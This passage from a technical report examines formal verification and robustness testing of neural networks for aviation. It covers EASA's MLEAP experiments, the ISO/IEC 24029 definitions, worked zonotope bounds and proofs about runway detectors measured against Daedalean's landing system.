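*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes an even simpler argument for networks that replace a lookup table, where the table already lists the right answer for every point on a grid. The developer runs the network on all the grid points and stores every deviation from the table. No untested points remain on the grid, so the generalisation gap there is zero by construction. The paper contrasts this with statistical bounds, which EASA acknowledges in its guidance are typically too loose for large networks. The guarantee covers only the grid, so either the aircraft must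 round its inputs to grid points or the developer needs a separate argument for the values in between.

Both approaches need a source of correct answers. When a network replaces an existing algorithm or table to save memory or computing time, engineers can use the original to generate as many correct answers as they need. Cofer identifies these as the cases where it may be possible to show that a network has no unintended behaviour. For the bearing network, each new correct answer requires data from a real bearing as it wears out. For a landing network, no existing formula gives the right runway corners for an arbitrary picture.

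## The MLEAP project and its robustness experiments, 2022 to 2024

EASA's fourth study, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), tried robustness methods on much larger networks, including image detectors and a speech transcriber. It ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million from the EU's Horizon Europe research programme, according to EASA's *MLEAP Stakeholders Day Conference* (2024). Three organisations carried it out: Airbus Protect, a risk-management subsidiary of Airbus; LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory; and Numalis, a Montpellier company that sells a verification tool.

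EASA wanted the project to identify concrete means of compliance for its learning assurance objectives. Separate tasks dealt with data quality, generalisation and robustness, and the robustness task also used ForMuLA's results as an input. That task covered four objectives from EASA's concept paper: the metrics and acceptable levels that applicants should set for robustness and stability (LM-02), the stability of the learning algorithm (LM-11), the stability of the trained model (LM-12), and the model's robustness in adverse conditions (LM-13). The experiments addressed the last three.

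The project's three aviation cases were the transcription of air traffic control radio, the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, and the detection of dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft. None of them is a landing system. The researchers first tried their methods on "toy" examples with public data, including image classification for a spacecraft lander.

### Statistical, empirical and formal methods

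The MLEAP Consortium classifies methods for assessing robustness as statistical, empirical or formal. Statistical methods run the network on many inputs, often with added noise, blur or fog, and measure how its performance changes. An expert then decides at what point the altered inputs stop being realistic. Empirical methods depend on human judgement, for example in field trials or when people grade outputs that have no single right answer. Formal methods include the solvers and over-approximations described earlier.

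Before the experiments, the consortium rated how well each group suits each question:

| Question | Statistical | Empirical | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the training algorithm stable? | Suitable | Not suitable | Not suitable, because training is too large to analyse |
| Is the trained model stable? | Suitable | Limited confidence | Suitable |
| Does it cope with corner cases? | Suitable | Only for specific dangerous scenarios | Together with statistical methods |
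| Can the system reach a forbidden state? | Not suitable | Not suitable | Suitable |
| Does the method scale? | By sampling | Needs people | Only around individual inputs |

Statistical tests of a trained model's stability are rated "suitable", but they can sample only a tiny share of the possible changes. The consortium calculates that a patch of 50 × 50 pixels has 3²⁵⁰⁰ versions, or more than 10¹¹⁹², if each pixel may shift up or down by one grey level.

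The consortium did not carry out empirical evaluations, because they need experts for each case and scale poorly.

### The ISO/IEC 24029 standards

Most of the consortium's definitions come from ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 sets out a general process in which the assessor states the robustness goals and metrics, plans the tests, runs them, analyses the outcome, interprets it and decides whether the goals are met. Part 2 covers formal methods. Between them, the two parts define four properties:

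- **Stability:** the output stays the same for all inputs in the region, f(x′) = f(x). This suits networks that choose a category.
- **Sensitivity:** the output changes by less than a set tolerance, ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε.
- **Relevance:** the inputs that most influence the output are the ones an expert would expect.
- **Reachability:** a system that applies the network repeatedly in a given environment never enters a forbidden state, such as a collision.

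A limit on how far a runway corner may move is called "sensitivity" in ISO/IEC 24029 and "stability" in EASA's concept paper. ISO/IEC also uses "robustness" for both ordinary and adverse conditions, and its standards do not cover the stability of the training algorithm. An applicant who cites an ISO/IEC assessment to EASA would therefore need to state which formula it established.

ISO/IEC asks the assessor to establish stability and sensitivity over the ODD, not just on a set of examples. The consortium's proofs for images and sound hold only around individual test inputs, so they do not establish these properties over the ODD.

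### How Saimple reaches an answer

Numalis's commercial verification tool, Saimple, uses abstract interpretation, which engineers already apply to conventional aircraft software. The tool represents all permitted versions of an input as one geometric shape, passes it through the network layer by layer, and obtains a shape that contains every output those versions can produce. Saimple's shapes are proprietary, but zonotopes are a published example of shapes that can be used this way.

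A zonotope writes each quantity as a centre plus shared noise terms that can take any value from −1 to 1. In the two-input network from the first section, with δ = 0.15, the inputs are x₁ = 0.5 + 0.15a and x₂ = 0.3 + 0.15b. The input to the first ReLU is 0.2 + 0.15a − 0.15b, which lies in [−0.1, 0.5], so the ReLU may be active or inactive. The tool encloses the ReLU's graph in a sloping band, which adds a noise term c:

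h₁ = 0.208 + 0.125a − 0.125b + 0.042c.

The second ReLU stays active, so h₂ = 0.3 + 0.15a + 0.15b. Subtracting gives

y = −0.092 − 0.025a − 0.275b + 0.042c,

which lies in about [−0.43, 0.25]. The true range is [−0.4, 0.2], and interval propagation gave [−0.6, 0.5]. The zonotope is tighter than the intervals here because the a terms in h₁ and h₂ largely cancel in the subtraction.

The requirement that y never exceeds 0.22 holds, but the zonotope cannot prove it, so the answer is "unknown". For a network that chooses a category, the tool proves stability if the lowest possible score of one category is above the highest possible score of every other. If the ranges overlap, the answer is again "unknown", but the consortium often describes such inputs as "unstable". Its counts of unstable inputs are therefore counts of inputs that the tool could not prove stable.

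Saimple also analyses relevance, using a method Numalis developed with the European Space Agency that calculates the range of each input's influence over a whole region. In the two-input network with δ = 0.2, the influence of x₁ ranges from −1 to 1, so a regional analysis would show the dependence that the saliency map at (0.5, 0.3) did not. A person still has to judge whether the result is acceptable.

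### Numalis's three roles

Numalis belonged to the consortium, presented the robustness results and supplied the tool for four of the six formal experiments. It is also the editor of the ISO/IEC 24029 documents, from which the consortium took its definitions. Numalis brought expertise to the project, but it also had a commercial interest in the finding that formal methods, and commercial tools for them, are useful.

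The MLEAP consortium graded ten tools based on their methods, their documentation and its "general knowledge" of them, without running them on a common problem. Saimple received the top grade for the stability of both trained and inference models, and was the only tool with a grade for relevance. The consortium also named Saimple and PyRAT as the tools that handle the largest networks.

The consortium marks nnenum as not applicable to stability, which is hard to defend because nnenum settled more of the bearing properties in the 2022 competition than any other tool, and some of those were local robustness properties. The competition's scores are a better guide to choosing a tool than the consortium's grades, although they include no results for Saimple on the bearing benchmark.

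### The crater classifier

The most informative formal results come from a toy example, a small convolutional network that decides whether an image contains a crater, to help a spacecraft avoid it on landing. The network takes greyscale images of 32 × 32 pixels and was trained on about 1,000 images from the Rosetta space mission. The consortium analysed it with ERAN, an academic tool based on abstract interpretation, and modified the tool substantially to handle custom kinds of noise.

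| Perturbation | Budget, in grey levels | Images proved stable |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel | 1 | 86% with zonotopes, 92% with polytopes |
| Every pixel | 2 | 5% with zonotopes, 12% with polytopes |
| Pixels on one streak | 15 | 99.8% |
| Pixels on one streak | 135 | 81% |
| Pixels on one streak | 255 | 50% |
| Pixels in a halo | 1 | 84% |
| Pixels in a halo | 5 | 60% |
| Pixels in a halo | 10 | 33% |

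Polytopes are shapes that follow the possible values more closely than zonotopes but take more computation. The first two rows cover 1,312 images. Using polytopes, ERAN proved 92% of images stable with a budget of 1 grey level and 12% with a budget of 2.

The consortium says the fall may have occurred because the network is fragile, because it is poorly trained, or because the over-approximation is too loose. Looseness is certainly part of the cause, since polytopes proved stability at 2 grey levels for 85 images that zonotopes did not. Attacking the remaining 1,155 images might have shown which have real counterexamples, but the consortium left that for future work. The network's true stability rate at 2 grey levels could therefore be anywhere from about 12% to nearly 100%.

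The streaks imitate gamma rays hitting the camera, and the halos imitate light scattered in the lens. A streak of 32 pixels that may each change by 255 levels is a larger total change than a shift of 2 levels in every pixel (8,160 against 2,048), but it is easier to analyse because it affects less of the network. If the first layer uses 3 × 3 filters, a horizontal streak one pixel wide affects only 3 of the 32 rows of each filter's output, while noise on every pixel affects all of them and can leave many more ReLUs undecided.

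The streak proofs do not cover all the operating conditions, which the consortium describes as allowing any number of streaks anywhere in the image. The counts in the table suggest that the proofs considered one streak position per image, and a proof for one position does not cover the others.

ERAN proved 68% of the images in one of the network's two classes stable to streaks and halos at the full budget of 255 levels, but only 25% in the other. The consortium attributes this gap to inadequate training on one class, which is plausible, though looser bounds for that class could have the same effect.

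To test the stability of the training algorithm, the consortium removed images from the training set and retrained the network. Accuracy varied by up to 20 percentage points, partly because the network treated craters seen from directly above and craters seen at a slant almost as separate classes, and removing too many images of one kind unbalanced the training set.

### Heartbeats, road scenes and rotated images

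Another toy network sorts heartbeat recordings of 188 readings each into five classes. The consortium used Saimple to check whether the class stays the same at two noise levels, whose values it did not report. For one abnormal rhythm, Saimple could not prove more than two-thirds of the recordings stable at the higher level. The researchers examined the recordings with poor stability and found several that people had mislabelled. This finding is reliable even though Saimple's "unknown" answers are ambiguous, because the researchers checked the labels themselves.

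The next experiment used a small version of YOLOv3, a widely used network that draws boxes around objects. The input was a colour image of 640 × 640 pixels (1,228,800 values) showing cars and pedestrians. Saimple took between 15 and 75 minutes per image to analyse noise confined to between 1% and 15% of the image's area. The consortium concludes that the analysis is feasible, but it doesn't report how strong the noise was or how many detections Saimple proved stable, so the experiment provides evidence only about running time.

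It also exposed a practical problem with detectors. The network calculates many more boxes than it displays, and hides those whose "objectness", a score for whether the box contains anything, is below a threshold. An over-approximation gives each score a range, and the tool has to track every hidden box whose range crosses the threshold, because that box might appear under noise. Without a filter that discards boxes that cannot reach the threshold, the result file can exceed several hundred gigabytes.

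The consortium studied rotation only by testing. On FashionMNIST, a public set of small pictures of clothing, adding slightly altered training images made a classifier more stable against small rotations and shifts. The benefit disappeared once the altered images outnumbered the originals.

### Visual inspection of aircraft

The inspection system uses YOLOv5, a newer detector with more than 21 million parameters, to mark damage in photographs that maintenance staff take of an aircraft. YOLOv5's default input is a colour image of 640 × 640 pixels. The researchers trained the network on a public image collection for four days, then adapted it in a few minutes with 3,695 Airbus images in three classes, two of which are kinds of dent (dent_al and dent_lb).

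The original network used SiLU, a smooth activation function that takes a lot of computation to over-approximate. The MLEAP Consortium replaced it with LeakyReLU, a variant of ReLU that multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero, and retrained the network. On the consortium's smaller test set, the change raised average precision, a score that combines precision and recall, from 52% to 80% for dent_al but lowered it from 67% to 15% for dent_lb.

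The formal analysis used the LeakyReLU network and the tests under adverse conditions used the SiLU network, so their results apply to different networks. An applicant who changes the activation function to make verification feasible would have to install the changed network on the aircraft.

#### The formal analysis

The researchers picked 48 test images at random. The network drew 105 boxes in these images and classified 61 of them correctly. Most boxes around dents measure 40 to 50 pixels on a side, and Saimple analysed noise in an area 10% to 20% larger than the box. Each analysis took about 30 minutes.

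With a budget of 1 grey level, Saimple proved all 105 boxes stable, whether or not the network had classified them correctly. The score ranges were narrow. In one image, the objectness of a confident box lay between 0.9296 and 0.9297, and that of a doubtful box between 0.4477 and 0.4616. Across the images, the ranges for boxes with objectness below 0.5 were about a hundred times as wide as for those above 0.9. The consortium says this pattern needs further study.

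With larger budgets, the ranges became too wide to prove anything. The method's limit on a network of this size was therefore somewhere above 1 grey level, even when the noise covered only a small part of the image.

Saimple proved for each of the 44 misclassified boxes that no change of 1 grey level in the area around the box would correct the error.

#### The tests under adverse conditions

The consortium tested the SiLU network on 522 images with blur, noise and brightness changes, but did not analyse these perturbations formally. In its conclusions, it recommends statistical methods for conditions at the border of the ODD, because formal methods work best on perturbations that can be specified precisely and that leave most of the input unchanged. Changes in blur and brightness alter every pixel by large amounts.

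Each test had a scale from 0 to 9:

| Perturbation | Strength at step n | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | Set by n/10 | Detection of dent_al fails at most steps; dent_lb drops sharply, then levels off at about 30% |
| Horizontal or vertical motion blur | 10n pixels | Neither class holds up |
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation n/10 | dent_al fails; dent_lb lasts slightly longer |
| Brightness | 1 + n/4 | Neither class holds up |

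The test steps are coarse. Motion blur at step 5 is 50 pixels long, about the length of a typical dent. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the sharp drops suggest, the first step of Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of about 25 grey levels. The proofs cover changes of up to 1 grey level, so the noise of a working camera would mostly fall between the proved and tested ranges.

When the researchers removed training images before the final adaptation, precision for dent_al stayed at about 55% until more than 60% of the images were gone. Results for dent_lb fluctuated, but they were very poor even with the full training set.

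### Air traffic speech

The speech case compares two transcription systems, Kaldi and Wav2Vec. Wav2Vec is a neural network that takes the sound wave directly, at 16,000 values per second. Its large version has 317 million parameters and its base version 95 million. The usual measure is the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. The target was a rate below 10%.

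The consortium describes its formal analysis of Wav2Vec as a world first. The researchers chose a single recording for its length and difficulty, and used Saimple to analyse it with noise on every value. They raised the noise limit in steps from 0.00001 to 0.008, and the words "thank" and "you" remained in the transcript at every step. Hardware limits ended the experiment before they found a noise level that changed the result, so the stable range may extend beyond 0.008.

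The experiment is hard to check. The consortium also displays the relevance of "thank you" and "minimum climb speed", but neither phrase appears in its transcription of the recording, which concerns a request from an aircraft about where to leave the runway. Even if the result is correct, it concerns two words in one recording.

In broader tests, speeding up 3,595 recordings had little effect on either system until they were about 25% shorter, after which Kaldi deteriorated faster than Wav2Vec. Kaldi also did very badly on German, Swiss German and Swiss French accents, with average word error rates between 88% and 91% at the original speed. The consortium notes that altering existing recordings cannot produce a new accent, so robustness to accents needs new data and human judgement. Formal tools are also difficult to apply to language because researchers have not agreed on a definition of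 local robustness for it.

Checking the stability of the training algorithm was practically impossible. The graphics card's 16 gigabytes of memory were not enough for the large models, and one training run on ordinary processors would have taken about 2,000 days. The smaller Wav2Vec model could be trained in 10 hours, but the retrained versions got nearly every word wrong. The consortium notes that an auditor checking LM-11 might need access to the applicant's computers or to equally expensive ones.

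### Collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is the only aviation case in which formal verification covered whole ranges of operating conditions. Its networks have only five inputs, and each property specifies a range for every input. The consortium ran nnenum, an exact verifier for ReLU networks, on ten properties that Katz and colleagues published in 2017 and that researchers have since used to compare tools.

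The consortium reports that nnenum proved seven of the ten properties for all the networks concerned and found counterexamples to the other three. Property 2 accounts for 35 of the counterexamples. It requires that the network never give "clear of conflict" the worst score of the five possible instructions when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The consortium gives no running time.

Three of its conclusions go further than the results support. It calls the properties reachability properties, which in ISO/IEC 24029 concern a sequence of decisions in a moving environment. The counterexamples it lists are single inputs, so the analysis covered single decisions and did not prove that two aircraft stay apart over a whole encounter.

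The consortium also suggests that the networks satisfy LM-12 almost automatically because they are linear, but ReLU networks are only piecewise linear, and a piece can be steep. For positive x, the network y = 1,000·ReLU(x) turns an input change of 0.01 into an output change of 10.

Finally, it argues that separate tests of edge cases are unnecessary because a proof over the whole ODD already covers them. That is correct where such a proof exists, but three of the ten properties failed, and the ten together do not specify the right answer for every encounter. The consortium regrets that, for the failed properties, nnenum does not show which parts of the input range are safe. Engineers could use this information to hand over to a fallback system in the unsafe parts.

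### Which results others can reproduce

The ACAS Xu result is the easiest to repeat, since the networks, the properties and nnenum are all public. The crater images and the original version of ERAN are public too, but repeating the crater experiment exactly would require the consortium's trained network and, for the streaks and halos, its changes to ERAN.

The remaining formal results depend on Saimple, whose methods outsiders cannot inspect. Anyone with a licence could rerun it, and a different sound tool could check its conclusions if the developers released the network. The heartbeat data and the road images are public, but the experiments cannot be repeated exactly because the noise levels are missing. The inspection case also depends on Airbus's photographs, so outsiders can check neither the proofs nor the tests. This is a serious limitation for the claim that all 105 boxes were stable,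 because a mistake in the tool would not show up in its output.

According to EASA, the project's models, data and tools were to remain available to the agency for two years after July 2024. EASA was also considering which cases to share more widely.

### The project's recommendations

The consortium recommends a different method for each of the three objectives its experiments addressed. For the learning algorithm (LM-11), applicants should retrain the network on different subsets of the data and compare the results, if they have the resources. For the stability of the trained model (LM-12), they should use formal methods. For robustness in adverse conditions (LM-13), they should use statistical tests and have experts devise particularly dangerous scenarios.

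The recommendation for LM-12 has strong support for networks with only a few inputs. For image networks, the experiments support a narrower claim, that formal methods can establish stability around chosen images when the noise is very small or confined to a small area. The consortium acknowledges that its proofs are mostly local, but also writes that formal methods measure stability over the "nominal part of the ODD", which none of its image experiments did.

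The consortium adds four practical recommendations:

1. Measure how far each input is from a change of class. If two classes lie close together, adjust the training data or settings to separate them.
2. List the disturbances that the ODD allows, model each one mathematically, and increase its strength until performance starts to degrade.
3. Use relevance to see whether the network relies on the right part of the input, and treat influence from irrelevant details as a sign of bias.
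4. Look for wrong labels among the inputs with the least stability.

The first and last depend on the "maximum stable space", the largest budget within which the output stays stable. An over-approximation can only underestimate it. In the two-input network with a tolerance of 0.25, the true maximum δ is 0.125, but zonotopes prove stability only up to about 0.117. For large networks the shortfall may be far greater and may differ between classes. A low measured value is therefore a good reason to examine an image, but it does not by itself show that the network is weak there.

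### What the inspection case implies for a runway network

Of the three aviation cases, visual inspection is the closest to landing, because both use a camera and a detector. The differences are still large:

| | MLEAP inspection network | Daedalean's landing networks |
|---|---|---|
| Full image | 640 × 640 by default | 512 × 512 |
| Area that noise may affect | A patch of up to about 60 × 60 pixels | The whole image, or the whole 128 × 128 crop |
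| Colour values affected | Up to about 10,800 | 786,432, or 49,152 for the crop |
| Parameters | More than 21 million | Four networks of about 2.25 million each, for runway geometry |
| Output | Class and objectness of a box | Runway geometry, as numbers |
| Conditions | Photographs taken during maintenance | A moving camera, changing distance, glare and fading light |

Network size alone does not rule out an analysis of the landing system. Its geometry networks have fewer parameters than YOLOv5, which Saimple analysed in about half an hour. But camera noise would affect every value in the runway crop, more than four times as many values as in the inspection experiment, where proofs failed above 1 grey level. Most of the crater classifier's proofs failed at 2 grey levels, even though its images have one forty-eighth as many values as the runway crop.

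The inspection network's output matters more here than its size. Saimple's results for that network cover whether a box contains a dent and what kind, and the consortium reports no bound on how far the box could move. A landing system could keep reporting "runway" with high confidence while its estimates of the runway's corners drift, and in the earlier example an error of one pixel in each corner coordinate produced height errors of about 5 m. The inspection result is relevant to the network that decides whether a runway is present, but it is not evidence that tolerances of a fraction of a pixel can be proved.

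Two observations probably do apply to vision-based landing. Doubtful detections had much wider score ranges than confident ones, so a distant or poorly lit runway may be harder to verify than a near one. Developers would then get the fewest proofs in the part of the approach where the altitude estimate is already most sensitive to error. Misclassified boxes were as stable as correct ones, so a landing network that mistakes a river for a runway may keep doing so under any noise of 1 grey level.

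The blur and brightness tests suggest which conditions to examine in a landing system, but their numerical results do not apply to one. A dent is a faint mark of about 50 pixels, while a runway seen from close by is a large shape with strong edges, which blur should affect less. The comparison is more reasonable when the runway is far away and covers only a few dozen pixels.

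## Formal verification of runway networks outside EASA, 2021 to 2026

EASA's four studies contain no proofs about landing networks, but others have produced some. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine proved a property of a small landing controller in 2022. In 2024, a team from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA proved that a runway detector tolerates very small changes to its input image.

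*Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues, 2021) tests a system that estimates the runway's distance and orientation from a camera and steers a simulated aircraft towards the runway. Falsification runs simulated landings in search of one that breaks a stated requirement, which is easier than proving that no failures exist. It tests the camera software, the controller and the aircraft's motion together, and the size of the image hardly matters.

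### Proofs about the aircraft's position

Santa Cruz and Shoukry avoided the need to describe every possible runway photograph by calculating the image from the aircraft's position. Their simplified camera sees only the two long edges of a runway 40 m wide and 3,000 m long, and each pixel is either on or off. They turned this camera into a neural network with hand-set weights and joined it to the controller they wanted to verify:

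1. Describe the aircraft's position by where the ends of a runway edge appear in the image.
2. Turn a pixel on if the runway edge crosses any of the pixel's four sides.
3. Express that crossing test with ReLUs.
4. Feed the resulting image to the controller, which outputs a pitch rate.

Step 3 works because two line segments cross when the endpoints of each lie on opposite sides of the other. The sign of a number indicates which side a point is on, so the test only has to compare signs. Two numbers a and b have the same sign exactly when |a + b| − |a| − |b| = 0. For 2 and 3 the result is 0, while for 2 and −3 it is −4. Since |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a), a ReLU network can do the whole test, using 68 ReLUs per pixel for each runway edge.

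The combined network takes a position and returns a command, so a verification tool can prove a property for a range of positions. Santa Cruz and Shoukry divided the possible positions into 4,096 cubes, each one pixel wide in the coordinates of step 1. For each cube, they calculated where the aircraft could be 0.1 seconds later if the command differed by at most μ from its value at the cube's centre. They then used a logic solver to search the resulting map of movements for a route to an unsafe state. The largest μ they accepted was 1.1 radians per second. Finally, they used the tool PeregriNN to check that the command stays within that limit across each cube.

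The controller has two layers of 128 neurons, or about 50,000 weights, and takes a 16 × 16 pixel image as input. PeregriNN took 76 seconds per cube on average. At that rate, all 4,096 cubes would take about 86 hours. Santa Cruz and Shoukry report that the controller satisfied the requirement.

That requirement was weak, because the unsafe state was a pitch of 1 radian (57°) with the aircraft 200 m high and 800 m along the runway axis, and the logic solver followed the aircraft for only 20 steps (2 seconds of flight). A limit of 1.1 radians per second also allows the pitch command to differ by up to 63° per second from its value at the centre of the cube.

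The method also needs much more computation as the image grows. At 512 × 512 pixels, the camera model would need about 17.8 million ReLUs for each runway edge. There would be 134 million cubes one pixel wide, and processing them at 76 seconds each would take a single computer over 320 years. Santa Cruz and Shoukry acknowledge that the method is limited by the number of pixels and cannot represent image noise.

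### Proofs about the box around the runway

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) used realistic images and a conventional perturbation budget in *Verification for Object Detection*. They took 40 synthetic images from LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), a data set of aerial images, and reduced them to 256 × 256 colour pixels. The images show Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather, at 0.6 to 2.0 km from the runway. The runway boxes cover 70 to 706 pixels, so the smallest measures roughly 8 × 9.

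Their network has three convolutional and three fully connected layers. The layer sizes imply about 16.9 million weights and 918,000 ReLUs. It outputs the four coordinates of one box but no score for whether a runway is present, so the proofs concern only where the box lies.

The property requires the predicted box to keep an overlap of at least 0.5 with the true one. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, the ratio behind the Jaccard distance in EASA's annex. Cohen and colleagues used Auto-LiRPA, a software library for linear relaxation, to find a range for each of the predicted box's four coordinates, then calculated the lowest overlap that any box within those ranges could have with the true one.

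The second calculation is hard because overlap is not a linear function of the coordinates. Suppose the true box runs from (10, 10) to (20, 20) and each predicted coordinate may be off by 1. Interval arithmetic gives a shared area between 64 and 100 and a predicted box area between 64 and 144. Combining the worst values gives an overlap of 64/(100 + 144 − 64) = 0.36, which fails the requirement. This bound is too low, because no predicted box has both an area of 144 and a shared area of 64.

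Cohen and colleagues observed that overlap always increases as a coordinate moves towards its true value. The worst case therefore has every coordinate at one end of its range, so only 16 boxes need checking. In this example, the worst box runs from (11, 11) to (19, 19) and has an overlap of 0.64, so the requirement holds.

This table shows the share of runway boxes for which each calculation proved the property. All the calculations used the linear relaxation method CROWN in the first step. The conversion to grey levels assumes that pixel values run from 0 to 1.

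| Change to the image | Size | Proved with interval arithmetic | Proved with the exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on every value | 0.10 grey levels | 25% | 97% |
| Noise on every value | 0.15 grey levels | 3% | 75% |
| Noise on every value | 0.20 grey levels | 0% | 28% |
| Same brightness shift everywhere | 1.0 grey levels | 78% | 94% |
| Same brightness shift everywhere | 1.5 grey levels | 39% | 86% |
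| Same brightness shift everywhere | 2.0 grey levels | 11% | 67% |
| Contrast | 1% | 69% | 83% |
| Contrast | 2% | 32% | 59% |
| Contrast | 3% | 13% | 38% |

The sample is small, but its exact size is unclear. The noise and brightness percentages match counts out of 36 images, perhaps because the network failed on the other four even when they were unaltered. The contrast percentages don't match any count out of 40 or fewer images.

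The noise budgets are also smaller than one grey level, the smallest change a camera can record in whole grey levels. If the network's input consists of 8-bit values, no other image lies within 0.1 grey levels of the original. Downscaling an image can create fractional values, because each small pixel may average many large ones. Averaging 100 pixels reduces independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 grey level to 0.1, but noise that shifts neighbouring pixels together does not shrink in this way.

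Cohen and colleagues found that the guarantee weakened with distance. With a brightness shift of half a grey level, the guaranteed overlap for one distant image on an approach fell to 0.34. They attribute this to an unstable network, but loose bounds could also explain it. The same pixel error also lowers the overlap more for a small box. If every edge moves inwards by one pixel, the overlap is 0.85 for a box of 26 × 26 pixels and 0.56 for one of 8 × 8.

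An overlap of 0.5 is a loose requirement for landing, because a box that covers only the far half of the runway's true box meets it while leaving out the two near corners. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) therefore also requires the predicted box to enclose the whole runway, since position estimates become unreliable with fewer than three visible corners. Conformal prediction uses labelled images to calibrate how far to enlarge the boxes, and its guarantee is statistical. Daedalean's software crops a wider area than the detected box, so it would tolerate some of these errors.

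Cohen and colleagues plot their running times but do not list them, and note that calculating the overlap takes negligible time compared with computing bounds for the network. They do not specify the distance from which a detector should be stable or the overlap it should guarantee. Requirements for the landing system would have to set both, but these are missing.

### From the box to the position

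A two-stage landing system also needs a proof for the network that locates the runway's reference points. *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues, 2023), a collaboration between Imperial College London, Boeing and the company Safe Intelligence, studies such networks. They mark the points by labelling the pixels of an image, and the aircraft's position and orientation (its pose) is calculated from those points.

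Cohen and colleagues list the budgets from that work beside their own. For white noise, Kouvaros's team could verify every image only at a budget of 10⁻⁸ on a scale from 0 to 1, and none at 10⁻³. A budget of 10⁻⁸ is about one 400,000th of a grey level and, for any pixel value above 0.125, smaller than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers. For brightness, the team verified 80% of images at a much larger budget, a shift of about 13 grey levels.

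Cohen and colleagues suggest combining the two stages by taking the smaller budget, which gives 10⁻⁸ for noise, and call this combination naive. Even with the smaller budget, it does not prove the whole system robust, because the second stage's proof covers noise on one fixed crop, while the first stage's proof allows the box to move. If the box moves by one pixel, so does the crop, and pixels along the runway's edges can change by a hundred grey levels. A proof for the whole system would have to show that the crop stays the same, or verify the second network on every crop that the first could produce.

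Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, use neither network. They calculate a region that must contain the camera's true pose, using only an image and the known shape of a target such as standard runway markings. Their event-based camera responds to changes in brightness and produces images whose pixels are either on or off.

The method divides the possible poses into boxes. For each box, it uses over-approximations from neural network verification to calculate in advance a set containing every pixel that the target could turn on from any pose inside. During operation, it discards every box whose poses could not have produced the camera's image. It then uses the positions of the target's corners to narrow the remaining boxes.

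A one-dimensional example shows how an image can limit the possible positions. With a focal length of 4,000 pixels, a runway 30 m wide appears 120,000/d pixels wide at a distance of d metres. If the runway appears 115 pixels wide, and noise could have changed that width by at most 1 pixel, the distance must lie between 1,034 and 1,053 m. A landing requirement would contain this kind of limit, and the calculation produces it without a separate tolerance for the network.

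The perturbation budget limits how many pixels noise may flip, rather than how much their grey level may change. Ladner and colleagues assume that noise never turns off pixels along the target's edges, because event-based cameras detect edges reliably. That assumption would fail if dirt or glare hid part of a runway marking. Their experiments on synthetic and real images produced tight estimates, but the method replaces a landing network rather than verifying one. It could serve as an independent check on a network's position estimate if the aircraft carried a suitable camera.

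### The gap to a 512 × 512 image

Verification tools have meanwhile moved on to larger image networks. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) had eight teams in 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, and 13 tools in 2026. The largest image network for which any tool produced proofs in 2026 was VGG16, a classifier with 138 million weights. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* lists 18 properties for it, with permitted changes ranging from one pixel to the whole image. α,β-CROWN proved all 18.

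| | Santa Cruz and Shoukry | Cohen and colleagues | VGG16 in the 2026 competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | About 50,000 weights, plus the camera model | About 16.9 million weights | 138 million weights |
| Image | 16 × 16, on or off | 256 × 256, colour | 224 × 224, colour |
| Input values | 256 | 196,608 | 150,528 |
| Compared with Daedalean's 786,432 | 3,072 times fewer | 4 times fewer | 5.2 times fewer |
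| Permitted change | Aircraft position within a cube | Noise of 0.1 or 0.2 grey levels | One pixel to all pixels, by an unstated amount |
| Guaranteed output | Pitch rate within 1.1 rad/s | Overlap of at least 0.5 | Same category |
| Tool | PeregriNN | Auto-LiRPA | α,β-CROWN |
| Proved | Controller reported safe | 97% or 28% of boxes | 18 of 18 |
| Time | 76 seconds per cube | Plotted only | Limit of 20 minutes on average |

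Image size is therefore no longer the main obstacle to formal verification. The runway detector's input is a quarter the size of Daedalean's full image and four times the size of the crop that Daedalean's geometry network receives. VGG16 has about 15 times as many weights as the four geometry networks together.

The gap is much larger in the perturbation budget and the output tolerance. To cover noise of 2 grey levels, the runway proofs would need a budget 20 times the one at which they succeeded for nearly every box. The gap in tolerance is even larger. The runway in the earlier landing calculation is 100 pixels wide at its near end, so an overlap of 0.5 allows the box to slide sideways by 33 pixels, whereas the corners had to be accurate to about 0.53 pixels. Such a box is good enough to choose a crop, but no study here proves a bound on corner positions as tight as the geometry requires.

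Verification of object detectors in the competition has the same limits. One benchmark uses a simplified YOLO network on 52 × 52 pixel images, which have 97 times fewer input values than Daedalean's image. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the benchmark's 72 properties. Each property requires only that at least one box still predicts the right object with enough confidence, so a proof does not limit how far the box may move. On a Collins benchmark with 1.2 million input values, the tools found counterexamples to all six properties.

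Developers can make proofs easier by including worst-case bounds in the training objective, a technique known as certified training. Cohen and colleagues suggest it for runway detection, but it reduces accuracy. For a classifier of 32 × 32 images in the 2026 competition, training for a budget of 2 grey levels gave 84% accuracy on unaltered images, and α,β-CROWN could verify 66% of the test images. With a budget of 8 grey levels, the figures fell to 57% and 35%. Any accuracy lost on a runway network would use up part of the tolerance the developers hoped to prove.

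Results still depend on the choice of tool. On a benchmark of small image transformers, ACT reported proving all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. No tool produced a counterexample, but ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, came second and gave no answers that the organisers counted as wrong.

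### Fog, glare, worn markings and new runways

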